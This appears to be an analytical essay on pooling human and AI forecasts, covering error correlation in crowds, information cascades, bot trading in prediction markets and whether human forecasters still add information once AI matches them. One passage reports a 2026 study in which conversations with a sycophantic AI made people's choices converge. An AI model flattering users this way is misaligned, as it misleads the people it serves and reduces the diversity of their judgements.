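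Along with the two forecasts, the record should include the time of each, the version of the machine, what the person saw and whether the machine had seen the person's number. Without the times, the effect of news that broke between the two forecasts could look like a benefit of the advice. Some people also improve an answer just by thinking again. Yan's experiment included a group that reviewed its answers without AI advice, and a forecasting platform could do the same on a random sample of questions.

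Asking for a blind forecast first doesn't have to take much longer. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, the median time per X-ray was 152 seconds in one group and 139 in the other, and the difference was not reliable. But people who know that only their revised forecast counts have little reason to be careful with the first one. The platform should score both forecasts and tell forecasters this before they start.

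## When many forecasters see the same AI or market price

A team loses what an analyst knows if that analyst follows the machine too closely. When a hundred analysts consult the same chatbot or watch the same market, their errors also become similar, so averaging their forecasts no longer cancels those errors.

### How many independent people a crowd is worth

Suppose n forecasters are equally good, each with an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The variance of the summed errors contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of their average:

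σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Only the second part shrinks as the crowd grows. The average of n independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/n, so 1 divided by the expression in brackets is the number of independent forecasters whose average would have the same variance as the crowd's.

| Error correlation | 10 people are worth | 100 people are worth | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
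| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred forecasts is about as accurate as averaging two independent ones. For yes-or-no events, the correlation should describe how far forecasts fall from the true probability rather than from the outcome, because luck in the outcome affects everyone's error.

Shared sources seem to matter more than shared methods. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) analysed forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical tournament. After allowing for question difficulty and individual accuracy, they found that people randomly assigned the same training shared no more errors than people with different training. But teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people from different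 teams. Teams may not have been assigned at random, so seeing each other's forecasts might not be the cause.

### Good advice for each person, a worse average

Suppose 100 people make forecasts with independent errors of variance 1, and an AI's forecast has an error of the same variance that is unrelated to theirs. Each person does best by averaging their own forecast with the AI's, which cuts their error variance from 1 to 0.5. But everyone's error now includes half of the AI's error, so the errors correlate at 0.5. As a result, the error variance of the crowd's average rises from 0.01 to about 0.25, even though each person's forecast is more accurate than before.

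This doesn't always happen. Let V be the error variance of the crowd's average without AI, A the AI's error variance and w the weight of advice. If everyone uses the same weight, the average after advice has an error variance of (1 − w)²V + w²A. That is lower than V only if

A < V × (2/w − 1)

If forecasters give the AI's advice a weight of 0.5, the advice does harm only when the AI's error variance is more than three times the crowd's. At 0.14, the average weight that researchers estimated for the SAGE forecasters, the limit rises to 13 times. Advice is therefore safest when people give it little weight, when the AI is about as accurate as the whole crowd, or when the crowd's error variance is large because the crowd is small or already shares many errors.

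In the next table, people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, so 100 people start with V = 0.208. Each person uses the weight that is best for their own forecast.

| AI's error variance | Weight of advice | One person after advice | Crowd average after advice | Best pool of blind average and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

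In the last row, the advice does improve the crowd's average, from 0.208 to 0.14. But averaging the blind forecasts and adding the AI's forecast once does better, because the advised crowd still gives the AI too much weight.

A platform that stored the blind forecasts can correct this. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* proposes "pivoting", which moves the average advised forecast towards or away from the average first forecast. In the table's first row, suppose people's first forecasts average 25% and the AI's forecast is 80%. Their advised average is 52.5%, but the best weight on the AI is 0.17, which gives 34.5%. The correction therefore moves the average about two thirds of the way back to 25%. In three laboratory experiments, the method was at least as accurate as the advised crowd, the unadvised crowd and the AI alone. Pivoting predates AI advice. *Neutral Pivoting* describes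 it as a remedy for the bias that any shared information causes, even in a large and skilled crowd.

The forecasting experiment with good and poor assistants left open whether people actually converge. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested this on 30 decision tasks and found that conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's choices converge. Flattery might be expected to push people apart, since the chatbot tells each user that their first leaning was right. Of the 249 experts surveyed about the experiment, 82.3% had expected a different result.

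### Does it help if people use different AIs?

Aitchison and colleagues found that many leading models make similar forecasts. A crowd that spreads its questions among different companies' models may therefore keep less of its diversity than it would if the models' mistakes were unrelated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured the correlation between models' errors and then asked whether human crowds had picked up the same errors.

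The first of three studies gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved questions from Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. By the crowd formula, three such models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. Spiro's figure of 1.3 is the limit as the number of models grows. All three models also gave probabilities that were 7 to 14 points too high on average.

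Luck in the outcomes raises this correlation, as it did in the comparison of GPT-5 with human forecasters. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on the same questions, so luck can account for at most roughly that much of the models' squared error. Removing that much leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' mistakes. This assumes the models hadn't already learned the answers in training, and Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probable leaks. The true figure is likely between 0.5 and 0.77. Some of the correlation may come from the models missing the same news rather than sharing a bias, because the prompt gave them only the question and its background.

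Splitting a crowd evenly among three models whose errors are this similar would cut the AI's contribution to the crowd's error variance by only 15% to 33%.

Newer models are more accurate, but copies of one model still often make the same mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater had language models infer which conventions their teammates were using in the card game Hanabi. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, yet the chance that three copies all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If the errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. Playing a card game is very different from forecasting world events, though the pattern fits the forecasting results.

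Spiro's second study tested whether AI had influenced people's forecasts. It used 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved in the direction of the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but both crowd and models could have been moving towards the truth. Once Spiro controlled for the eventual outcome, the crowd had moved only 2.3% of the way to the models' forecasts, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%.

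That coefficient is in effect a weight of advice for the whole crowd. The interval excludes the 0.14 estimated for SAGE but not a small influence, and Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found.

The timing is a bigger limitation. The second measurement came about two months after ChatGPT's release, so the study provides almost no evidence about later years, when forecasters used AI routinely. Spiro also generated the AI forecasts in 2025, with models that nobody could have consulted in early 2023. Every forecaster gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no comparison group. Even a clear shift towards the models could have come from news that reached both the forecasters and the models. An experiment that randomly gave some forecasters AI access would provide much better evidence of cause.

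The third study compared the subjects on which people and models forecast too high or too low. Across five subjects, the pattern of human bias had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' pattern before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. That is plausible, but five subjects are very few for a correlation, and the technology figures come from only 16 questions before ChatGPT and 8 after. The published table also gives a single AI pattern for both periods, and about three quarters of the questions came from the earlier period. If the AI pattern combines both periods, the models and the earlier crowd were mostly forecasting the same events, and a run of surprising outcomes would have made both look wrong in the same direction.

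### When later forecasts add nothing

The order in which people see information matters in a crowd, as it does for one person. Suppose a platform publishes an AI forecast that an event has a 60% chance of happening, then asks people one at a time to answer yes or no, showing each person all the earlier answers. Each person also has one private clue that is right two thirds of the time, so it either doubles or halves the odds. The first person's clue favours the event, and the next five people's clues are against it.

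| Person | Private clue | Own probability | Public answer | Own probability if everyone had reported probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | 75% | Yes | 75% |
| 2 | Against | 60% | Yes | 60% |
| 3 | Against | 60% | Yes | 43% |
| 4 | Against | 60% | Yes | 27% |
| 5 | Against | 60% | Yes | 16% |
| 6 | Against | 60% | Yes | 9% |

Person 1 would have said no with the opposite clue, which would have put them at 43%. Everyone can therefore infer the clue from the yes, and the public forecast rises to 75%. Person 2's clue is unfavourable and lowers their own forecast to 60%, but they still say yes. They would also have said yes with a favourable clue, so person 3 learns nothing from their answer and starts from the same 75%, as does everyone after. All six people say yes, although combining their clues with the AI's forecast gives 9%.

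Economists call this an information cascade, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory. Each person in the example acts rationally and does the best they can for their own answer, but the group does worse as a result.

If the AI's 60% is well calibrated, a crowd following this procedure settles on the right answer only 74% of the time, however many people join. From 60%, a yes starts a cascade toward yes. A no lowers the public forecast to 43%, where a second no starts a cascade toward no and a yes returns the forecast to 60%. The crowd ends on yes with probability 6/7 if the event is going to happen, and on no with probability 4/7 if it isn't, so its chance of being right is 0.6 × 6/7 + 0.4 × 4/7, or about 0.74. A majority vote of 100 people who followed only their own clues would almost never be wrong.

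The last column of the table shows the simplest way to avoid this problem, which is to report a probability instead of a yes or no. The next person can infer from a reported 60% that the clue was unfavourable, but can't infer that from a yes. The problem returns if a forecaster sees 75% on the screen, believes 60% and files 75% because it seems close enough.

People could also share the evidence itself. *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 perfectly rational agents who shared evidence honestly. Each began with one piece of evidence of known quality. Agents passed on their best pieces, sharing evidence for each side in proportion to their current belief in it. Sharing more evidence made the group more accurate when agents mixed widely. When they mostly met agents who already agreed with them, it made the group less accurate, because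 those who started out wrong kept collecting evidence for the wrong side.

### What a price does that an average doesn't

In a market, person 2 could have revealed their evidence by trading. When a contract that pays $1 if the event happens sells for 75 cents, someone who believes the chance is 60% expects to gain 15 cents by selling it. The sale lowers the price, which shows everyone that someone has unfavourable evidence. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) shows that price adjustments prevent herding when traders are uncertain only about how news affects the value. This protection weakens if traders are also unsure how well informed the others are.

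A prediction market combines traders' evidence into a price and shows them that price before they trade again. Traders can then correct the price, but those who have seen it can no longer give a blind forecast.

Traders with more money and stronger incentives move the price more, so it isn't an average of beliefs. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) studied the exchange Kalshi in the month before the 2024 US election. Its traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. Traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of where they lived. People who traded only once mostly backed Kamala Harris, but they had little influence on the price.

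Crane and Strumpf report that markets without tight betting limits had Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185 in the national race, against 0.241 to 0.252 for models based on polls. This is weaker evidence than the gap suggests, because a national race has only one outcome. The scores are equivalent to giving Donald Trump about a 58% chance instead of about 50%, and he won. Their stronger evidence, on who moves the price, suggests that a market doesn't need many independent people if a few well-funded traders have good evidence. This may fail where little money is at stake. On 24 House races with under $250,000 of trading in total, a polling model scored better than Kalshi, at 0.192 against 0.241.

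### Researchers and software agents in one market

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, built markets in which people and software agents traded together. The contracts paid out if a published finding in social science held up when other researchers repeated the study. The agents had learned from 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and where it was published. The human traders could read the paper. In April 2023, 97 researchers took part in six 12-hour events, each covering five findings from a different field.

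An automated market maker called the logarithmic market scoring rule set the prices. It sells contracts to anyone, and under the standard rule

log-odds of the price = (yes contracts held − no contracts held) / b

The constant b sets how hard the price is to move. Each contract shifts the log-odds by the same amount, whoever buys it. If b were 50, moving the price from 50% to 73% would take 50 contracts and cost about $31. Each person had $25 per market and each agent had $500, so the balance between human and machine evidence depended heavily on the budgets and settings the researchers chose. They tuned the settings to stop either side from dominating.

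For economics, sociology and psychology, the researchers also ran markets with only people and only agents. The published final prices for those 15 findings give these Brier scores:

| Forecast | Brier score on 15 findings |
|---|---|
| Agents only | 0.262 |
| People and agents in one market | 0.258 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| People only | 0.244 |
| Simple average of the two separate markets | 0.239 |

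Averaging the separate markets did better than letting people and agents trade together, as one would expect if joint trading lost some independent information. But the gap of 0.019 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.03, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. One human-only price may also be a mistake. The results table lists it as 0.23 but records the prediction as "replicated". If 0.23 was the price of the opposite contract, the human-only score improves to 0.208.

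Chakravorti and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that hybrid markets consistently matched or beat the alternatives. People alone did much better in psychology, with an average error of 0.378 against 0.523 for the hybrid, and agents alone did better in marketing and education. Across all 30 findings, the hybrid scored 0.246 and the agents 0.249. Giving every finding a 57% chance of replicating, which was the share that did, would also have scored 0.246.

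*PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a public review whose first author uses a pseudonym, points out that the agents predicted successful replication all 30 times, at prices between about 0.62 and 0.76. Agents that barely distinguish one finding from another have little independent information to contribute. The experiment is therefore a poor test of hybrid markets in general, and it provides little evidence about current language models, which can read the paper as the human traders did.

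Some participants said afterwards that they had looked at price trends before trading. In a market where software agents place most of the orders, the agents' evidence then affects the price twice, first through their own trades and again through the trades of people who follow those trends.

### How much of the trading is automated?

Public trading records don't show whether a person or a program placed an order, so researchers usually infer it from how often an account trades. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, an April 2026 Bloomberg News analysis by Silverman, Popper and Patino, examined every account active on Polymarket since the start of 2025. It counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active or made 1,000 trades in all. By this definition, bots were a small share of accounts but produced most of the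 trading volume. Crane and Strumpf's data suggest something similar for Kalshi in 2024. Traders who made more than 5,000 trades in one month, or about 150 a day, were 0.2% of users but accounted for 79% of volume. Few people would make that many trades by hand.

Other figures are less useful for this purpose. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes 79.2% of the money on Polymarket to the top 1% of accounts, but a wealthy account isn't necessarily automated. Trading volume is also an unreliable measure. Fortune (2025) reported a Columbia University estimate that wash trading, in which users rapidly buy and sell the same contracts, made up a quarter of Polymarket's trading over three years.

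A bot can also trade without making a forecast. If "yes" costs 48 cents and "no" costs 50, a program can buy both for 98 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens. Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, reports that arbitrage traders took about $40 million from Polymarket in a year. Silverman and colleagues cite research by Joshua Della Vedova, who found that bots made money by trading earlier and at better prices, while ordinary traders lost money even though they picked the right outcome more often.

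Some traders do bring evidence to the market. According to crypto.news, researchers at London Business School and Yale classed 3.14% of Polymarket accounts as skilled winners, whose orders predicted both price movements and final outcomes. Other traders may then copy them. In markets on military events, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* found that accounts placing narrowly targeted long-shot bets traded first, and large traders and bots followed. Copying moves the price towards the truth sooner if the first trader has inside knowledge. But if the first trader is guessing, the copies look like agreement among several informed people, and this uncertainty about who is informed weakens Avery and Zemsky's protection against herding.

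So software probably places most orders on the largest exchanges, but none of these figures measures the share of trading that follows a language model's forecast. Anyone who pools a market price with a model's forecast needs to know that share. Suppose human traders alone would price an interest rate cut at 80%, a widely used model says 55%, and bots running that model have pulled the price down to 70%. Averaging the 70% with the model's 55% gives 62.5%, while averaging the human traders' 80% with the model's 55% gives 67.5%. The first average is lower because it counts the model twice, as happens when an advised forecast is averaged with the advice. Weights fitted to past prices would correct for this on average, but only while the bots' share of trading stayed the same.

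## Whether humans still add information to equally accurate AI

An organization that pays people to forecast alongside an AI system will eventually ask whether it still needs the people. The argument for dropping them has three premises:

1. AI systems now forecast as accurately as the best people.
2. What those people know is public, so an AI system that searches the web has it too.
3. Adding a forecast that contains nothing new only adds noise.

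Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns accuracy, which is the easiest of the three to measure.

### How close the scores are

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The AI systems had caught up in May on questions generated from databases, and in July one of them ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions for the first time. That system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. A test of whether it was only as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy but don't establish it. The institute likewise noted that the intervals overlap a lot and fit parity better than an AI lead.

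The comparison is also indirect, because today's AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions. Dominus found that 39 superforecasters had answered one set of questions on a single day in July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions had since resolved. The benchmark subtracts the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's score on the same questions. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354), and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220 (0.0055 to 0.0403). These intervals are wide enough that either could be well ahead of the other.

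Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human forecasts, replied that the 2024 forecasters had worked mostly alone and hardly updated, whereas its own superforecasters discuss questions and revise their answers. It also objected that the human forecasts were old, a caveat the institute also lists. Good Judgment also claims that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its client work, but this is much weaker evidence because Good Judgment gives no scores and concedes that the sample is small. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

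Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, because its professional forecasters and the bots (AI forecasting systems built by companies and hobbyists) answer the same questions. Ten professionals form one team. The other consists of the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals didn't answer. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. On each question, the bot team scores

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

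A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores for six seasons. The last column shows what each average would mean on a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70% chance.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Equivalent bot forecast |
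|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer gap of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% interval from roughly −6.5 to +6. In the last column's terms, the bots' equivalent forecast could be from 66% to 74%. So the two teams may not be exactly level, but the large human lead of early 2025 has gone. Individual professionals still took the top four places in a combined ranking of people and bots, and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

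*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses up to May, casts doubt on several earlier claims of parity with human forecasters because they relied on questions that had already resolved, whose answers can turn up in a model's searches. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem by using questions that have not yet resolved.

Both mostly ask whether something will happen, but decision-makers often want to know what would follow if it did. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The premise that AI is as accurate as humans is therefore approximately true for ordinary tournament questions and unproven elsewhere.

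### What averaging gains at parity

Suppose the human and the AI have the same error variance, σ², and their errors have a correlation of r. Putting equal spreads and equal weights into the earlier formula for a pool gives an error variance of

σ² × (1 + r) / 2

If the correlation r between the human's and the AI's errors is 0.5, averaging their forecasts gives an error variance a quarter lower than either forecaster's own. Averaging helps unless r is exactly 1, so equal accuracy alone is no reason to drop either forecaster. An organization has a better case for dropping the human when the AI is much more accurate.

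How much more accurate the AI must be before the human forecast stops helping depends on the correlation between their errors. The last two columns below show how many times larger the human's error spread can be than the AI's before this happens.

| Error correlation | Variance of the average at parity | Limit for a simple average | Limit for the best positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.73 | None |
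| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

If human and AI errors have a correlation of 0.8, a simple average becomes worse than the AI alone once the human's error spread is 11% larger than the AI's. Giving the human forecast a small, well-chosen weight still helps until that spread is 25% larger. This is why weaker models could improve stronger forecasts in the pooling experiments, and the same reasoning applies to weaker humans.

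For Brier scores there is a version that doesn't require an estimate of the correlation. If two forecasters have the same score, their simple average improves on it by a quarter of their mean squared disagreement:

gain at parity = E[d²] / 4

A typical disagreement of 10 points gives a gain of 0.0025, and one of 20 points gives 0.01. Disagreement between equally accurate forecasts therefore guarantees a gain, but some or all of it may come from cancelling noise rather than from independent information.

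If averaging a human forecast with an AI's helps only by cancelling noise, a second AI could replace the human at lower cost. Suppose a second AI is as accurate as the first and their errors correlate at 0.8. Averaging their forecasts would cut the error variance by 10%. Averaging the first AI's forecasts with those of an equally accurate human team would cut it by 25% if their errors correlate at 0.5, but by only 5% if they correlate at 0.9. An evaluation should therefore compare adding the human team with adding the best alternative AI, as well as with using the first AI alone.

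Adding more machines also has limits. In Wilson's summer results, the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The premise about noise holds for forecasters who are much less accurate than the pool they join, but not for two equally accurate forecasters who make different mistakes.

### A tournament where the human added nothing

The clearest evidence for dropping the human comes from *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), in which people and language models predicted which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter. The projects were still raising money at the time. About twenty models compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. Between them, 346 managers made the same comparisons, each judging three pairs. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects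 on camera, without AI or search.

The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the final one, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is chance.

| Ranking | Correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |
| Best model and best investor combined | 0.67 |
| Best two-model combination reported | 0.77 |

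The best model scored 0.74 alone but 0.67 when combined with the best investor. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a company makes worse decisions by adding human judgement to a better machine.

A rough check using the published figures suggests that even the best possible weighting of the investor's and model's rankings would have raised the score only from 0.740 to about 0.741. The check assumes a correlation of about 0.58 between the two rankings, which is the value needed for an equal-weight average to score 0.67. It also matches the top of the range that Csaszar and colleagues report for investors and leading models. The investor's ranking contained almost nothing useful that the model's ranking lacked.

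Thirty projects are too few to settle the matter. The gap of 0.29 between the best model and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063. By a similar rough calculation, the data are also compatible with an investor who could have helped raise the score to nearly 0.79.

Choosing the best model in hindsight also makes the combination look worse than it would in practice. A company would have had to choose a model before the campaigns closed. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, the models' accuracy ranking correlated at only 0.54 with their ranking in the first test. A company could easily have picked a worse model, whose forecasts an investor might have improved.

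The humans and the AI in the experiment also weren't equally accurate, and the design made it almost impossible to use private knowledge. Everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, written by GPT-5, which left out the project's name, the money raised so far and the backers' comments. An investor who knew a founder or had tried a prototype would have struggled to recognize the project. Investors could still draw on general experience, but a model trained on a large part of the world's writing has a good substitute for that. So the result supports dropping a less accurate person who has only the same information as the model, but it doesn't cover a person who has other information.

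### What people may still know alone

The premise that human knowledge is public has become more plausible as AI systems have learned to search. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an AI forecaster that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. De Neufville writes that a model can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. De Neufville works with Preseen, which built the forecaster, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville now thinks tacit knowledge, the feel for how things tend to go, matters less in forecasting than it once seemed to.

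These examples show that the machine holds public information that people lack. They don't show that it holds everything people have. At least three kinds of evidence can stay out of its reach:

- **Inside knowledge:** an employee may know that a product launch has slipped, or an official may know how a minister intends to vote.
- **Unpublished facts:** a laboratory has trial results before it publishes them, and a company has this week's orders.
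- **Local observation:** a shopkeeper can see that a competitor has closed, and a resident can see how many people have turned up to vote.

People can also get some public evidence more easily than AI can. De Neufville mentions web pages that a person can read but an AI agent can't, though developers will probably fix that.

Tournaments are poor places to look for private evidence. Metaculus professionals answer questions on everything from car deliveries to global temperatures, and nobody has inside knowledge of all those subjects. Even if these generalists added nothing to the best bots, a company couldn't conclude that its own engineers add nothing. The engineers might be worse forecasters overall but still more useful to ask, because they may have private evidence about the company's work.

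Average scores can hide this kind of contribution. Suppose an employee has decisive private evidence on one question in twenty. The AI gives that event a 50% probability, and the employee's evidence justifies either 95% or 5%. Using the evidence would lower the expected Brier score on that question from 0.25 to 0.0475. Averaged over all twenty questions, the improvement is 0.010, four times the gain from averaging two equally accurate forecasters who typically differ by 10 percentage points. The employee would be worth consulting on that question even if they knew nothing about the other nineteen.

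People may also help by interpreting the same evidence differently. Good Judgment gives the example of the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 decision, when its superforecasters held at a 100% chance of a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improved the Brier score by only 0.0064, and would have worsened it by 0.15 if the Fed had not cut. Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, but one confident success is not enough to distinguish better judgement from overconfidence.

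Humans can also help by catching blunders. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes bots that assumed an open question had already been resolved, and one bot that lost 80 points on a single question because it confused units. A person who noticed such a mistake would improve the forecast without knowing anything new about the event.

Metaculus professionals also use language models, according to the same review, and de Neufville says that top human forecasters already rely on AI to find information. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts, but AI may still have influenced those forecasts. If so, the Metaculus comparison is partly between hybrid and machine forecasts. AI help would make the professionals more accurate but also make their errors more like the bots', so it could keep the two groups equally accurate while reducing the benefit of averaging their forecasts.

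Dominus points out that ForecastBench's superforecasters, like the AI systems, saw market prices on all 90 of their market questions, and one wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right". The human and AI forecasts therefore share a starting point, the crowd forecast, and the benefit of combining them depends on whether people and machines improved on it in the same way.

### The test that is missing

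ForecastBench's current figures can't show how much the superforecasters would add to Cassi's system, because no question has a forecast from both. Suppose both had answered the same market questions and beaten the market by the margins reported above. If their departures from the market price were uncorrelated, adding both departures to the price would beat it by 0.0173 + 0.0220, or about 0.039. If the departures were identical, the superforecasters would add nothing and the margin would stay at about 0.02.

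Metaculus has both teams' forecasts on the same questions, but nobody seems to have published a score for the two combined, for either the spring or the summer season. That score would be the most important missing test of the argument for dropping the human.

The published results do allow a rough estimate. If the bot team's score on a question is s, a simple average of the two teams' probabilities scores about

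s/2 + s²/800

against the professionals. The first term is halfway between the teams, and the second is the benefit of averaging. (This is an approximation that slightly overstates the benefit if the teams were very far apart on a few questions.) Wilson's p-value implies that s typically varied by about 32 points from question to question, if the summer season had about 100 shared questions, as the spring one did. The average would then have scored about 1.1 points better than the professionals and 1.4 better than the bots. In the spring, when the teams' scores were closer together on each question, the average would have been about level with the professionals and 1.0 better than the bots.

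My best guess is that the professionals would have improved the bots' forecasts by about one point, which is like moving from 70% to 70.7% on an event that happens. But the 95% interval for the summer gain over the bots runs from about −2 to +5, and the interval for the two seasons combined also includes zero. Metaculus could calculate the exact figure by averaging forecasts it already holds.

A gain of that size might not justify the cost. Alexander writes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while the review of Metaculus's analyses found that the most successful bots in one tournament spent about $1.40 per question. For thousands of routine questions, dropping the human could be sensible even if the human still adds a little information. This argument is based on cost, not redundancy, and it is weaker when a single decision is worth millions.

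A proper test would score three forecasts on the same questions: the bot team alone, the bot team with another strong AI, and the bot team with the professionals. The second is needed to tell whether people add something that another AI wouldn't. The test would also need far more questions than one season provides. If people and bots each score 0.085 and typically differ by 10 percentage points, the expected gain from combining them is 0.0025. Detecting that gain at two standard errors would take more than 500 questions, or at least five seasons at the current rate.

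Other datasets are still too small. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts forecasts by political experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side. This is the right kind of data, but expert medians are available for only six events, and the forecasts were made on different dates.

Good Judgment says in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that it has consistently favoured combining superforecasters with AI over using either alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's new round could directly test whether the combination is better if the superforecasters and the leading AI systems answer the same questions. The institute would also need to collect at least some of the human forecasts without showing the forecasters market prices or letting them use AI.

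## Forecasting AI progress with people and models

AI systems now forecast most public events about as well as the best people do, but neither has a good record of forecasting AI itself. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, though some experts doubt that this is a special problem. Combining human and AI forecasts won't correct an error that both share.

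### What forecasters expected in 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three questions were about scores on the tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

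| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 16.1% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 31.8% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.5% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters, 0.58 for the experts and 0.69 for the average of the two. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Extremizing would have made the combined forecast worse. The superforecasters' overall average was 9.7% and the experts' was 24.6%, and multiplying the average of their log-odds by √3 lowers the combined probability from 16% to 5%.

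Bad luck is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' results, though a possible one. If their probabilities were right and the four outcomes were independent, all four would happen about once in 32,000 times. The outcomes weren't independent, since faster progress in language models would make all of them more likely. But however closely the outcomes were related, the chance of all four could not exceed 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave the least likely one. The corresponding figures for the experts are 1 in 500 and 8.6%.

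Because the four outcomes are so closely related, they are also weak evidence that experts forecast AI better than superforecasters do. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times the actual amount of carbon dioxide from the air. Raising every forecast of technological progress would therefore have made the AI forecasts more accurate and the climate forecasts less accurate.

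### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a monthly survey that began with 339 experts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Although the forecasts are recent, events have already made some of them out of date.

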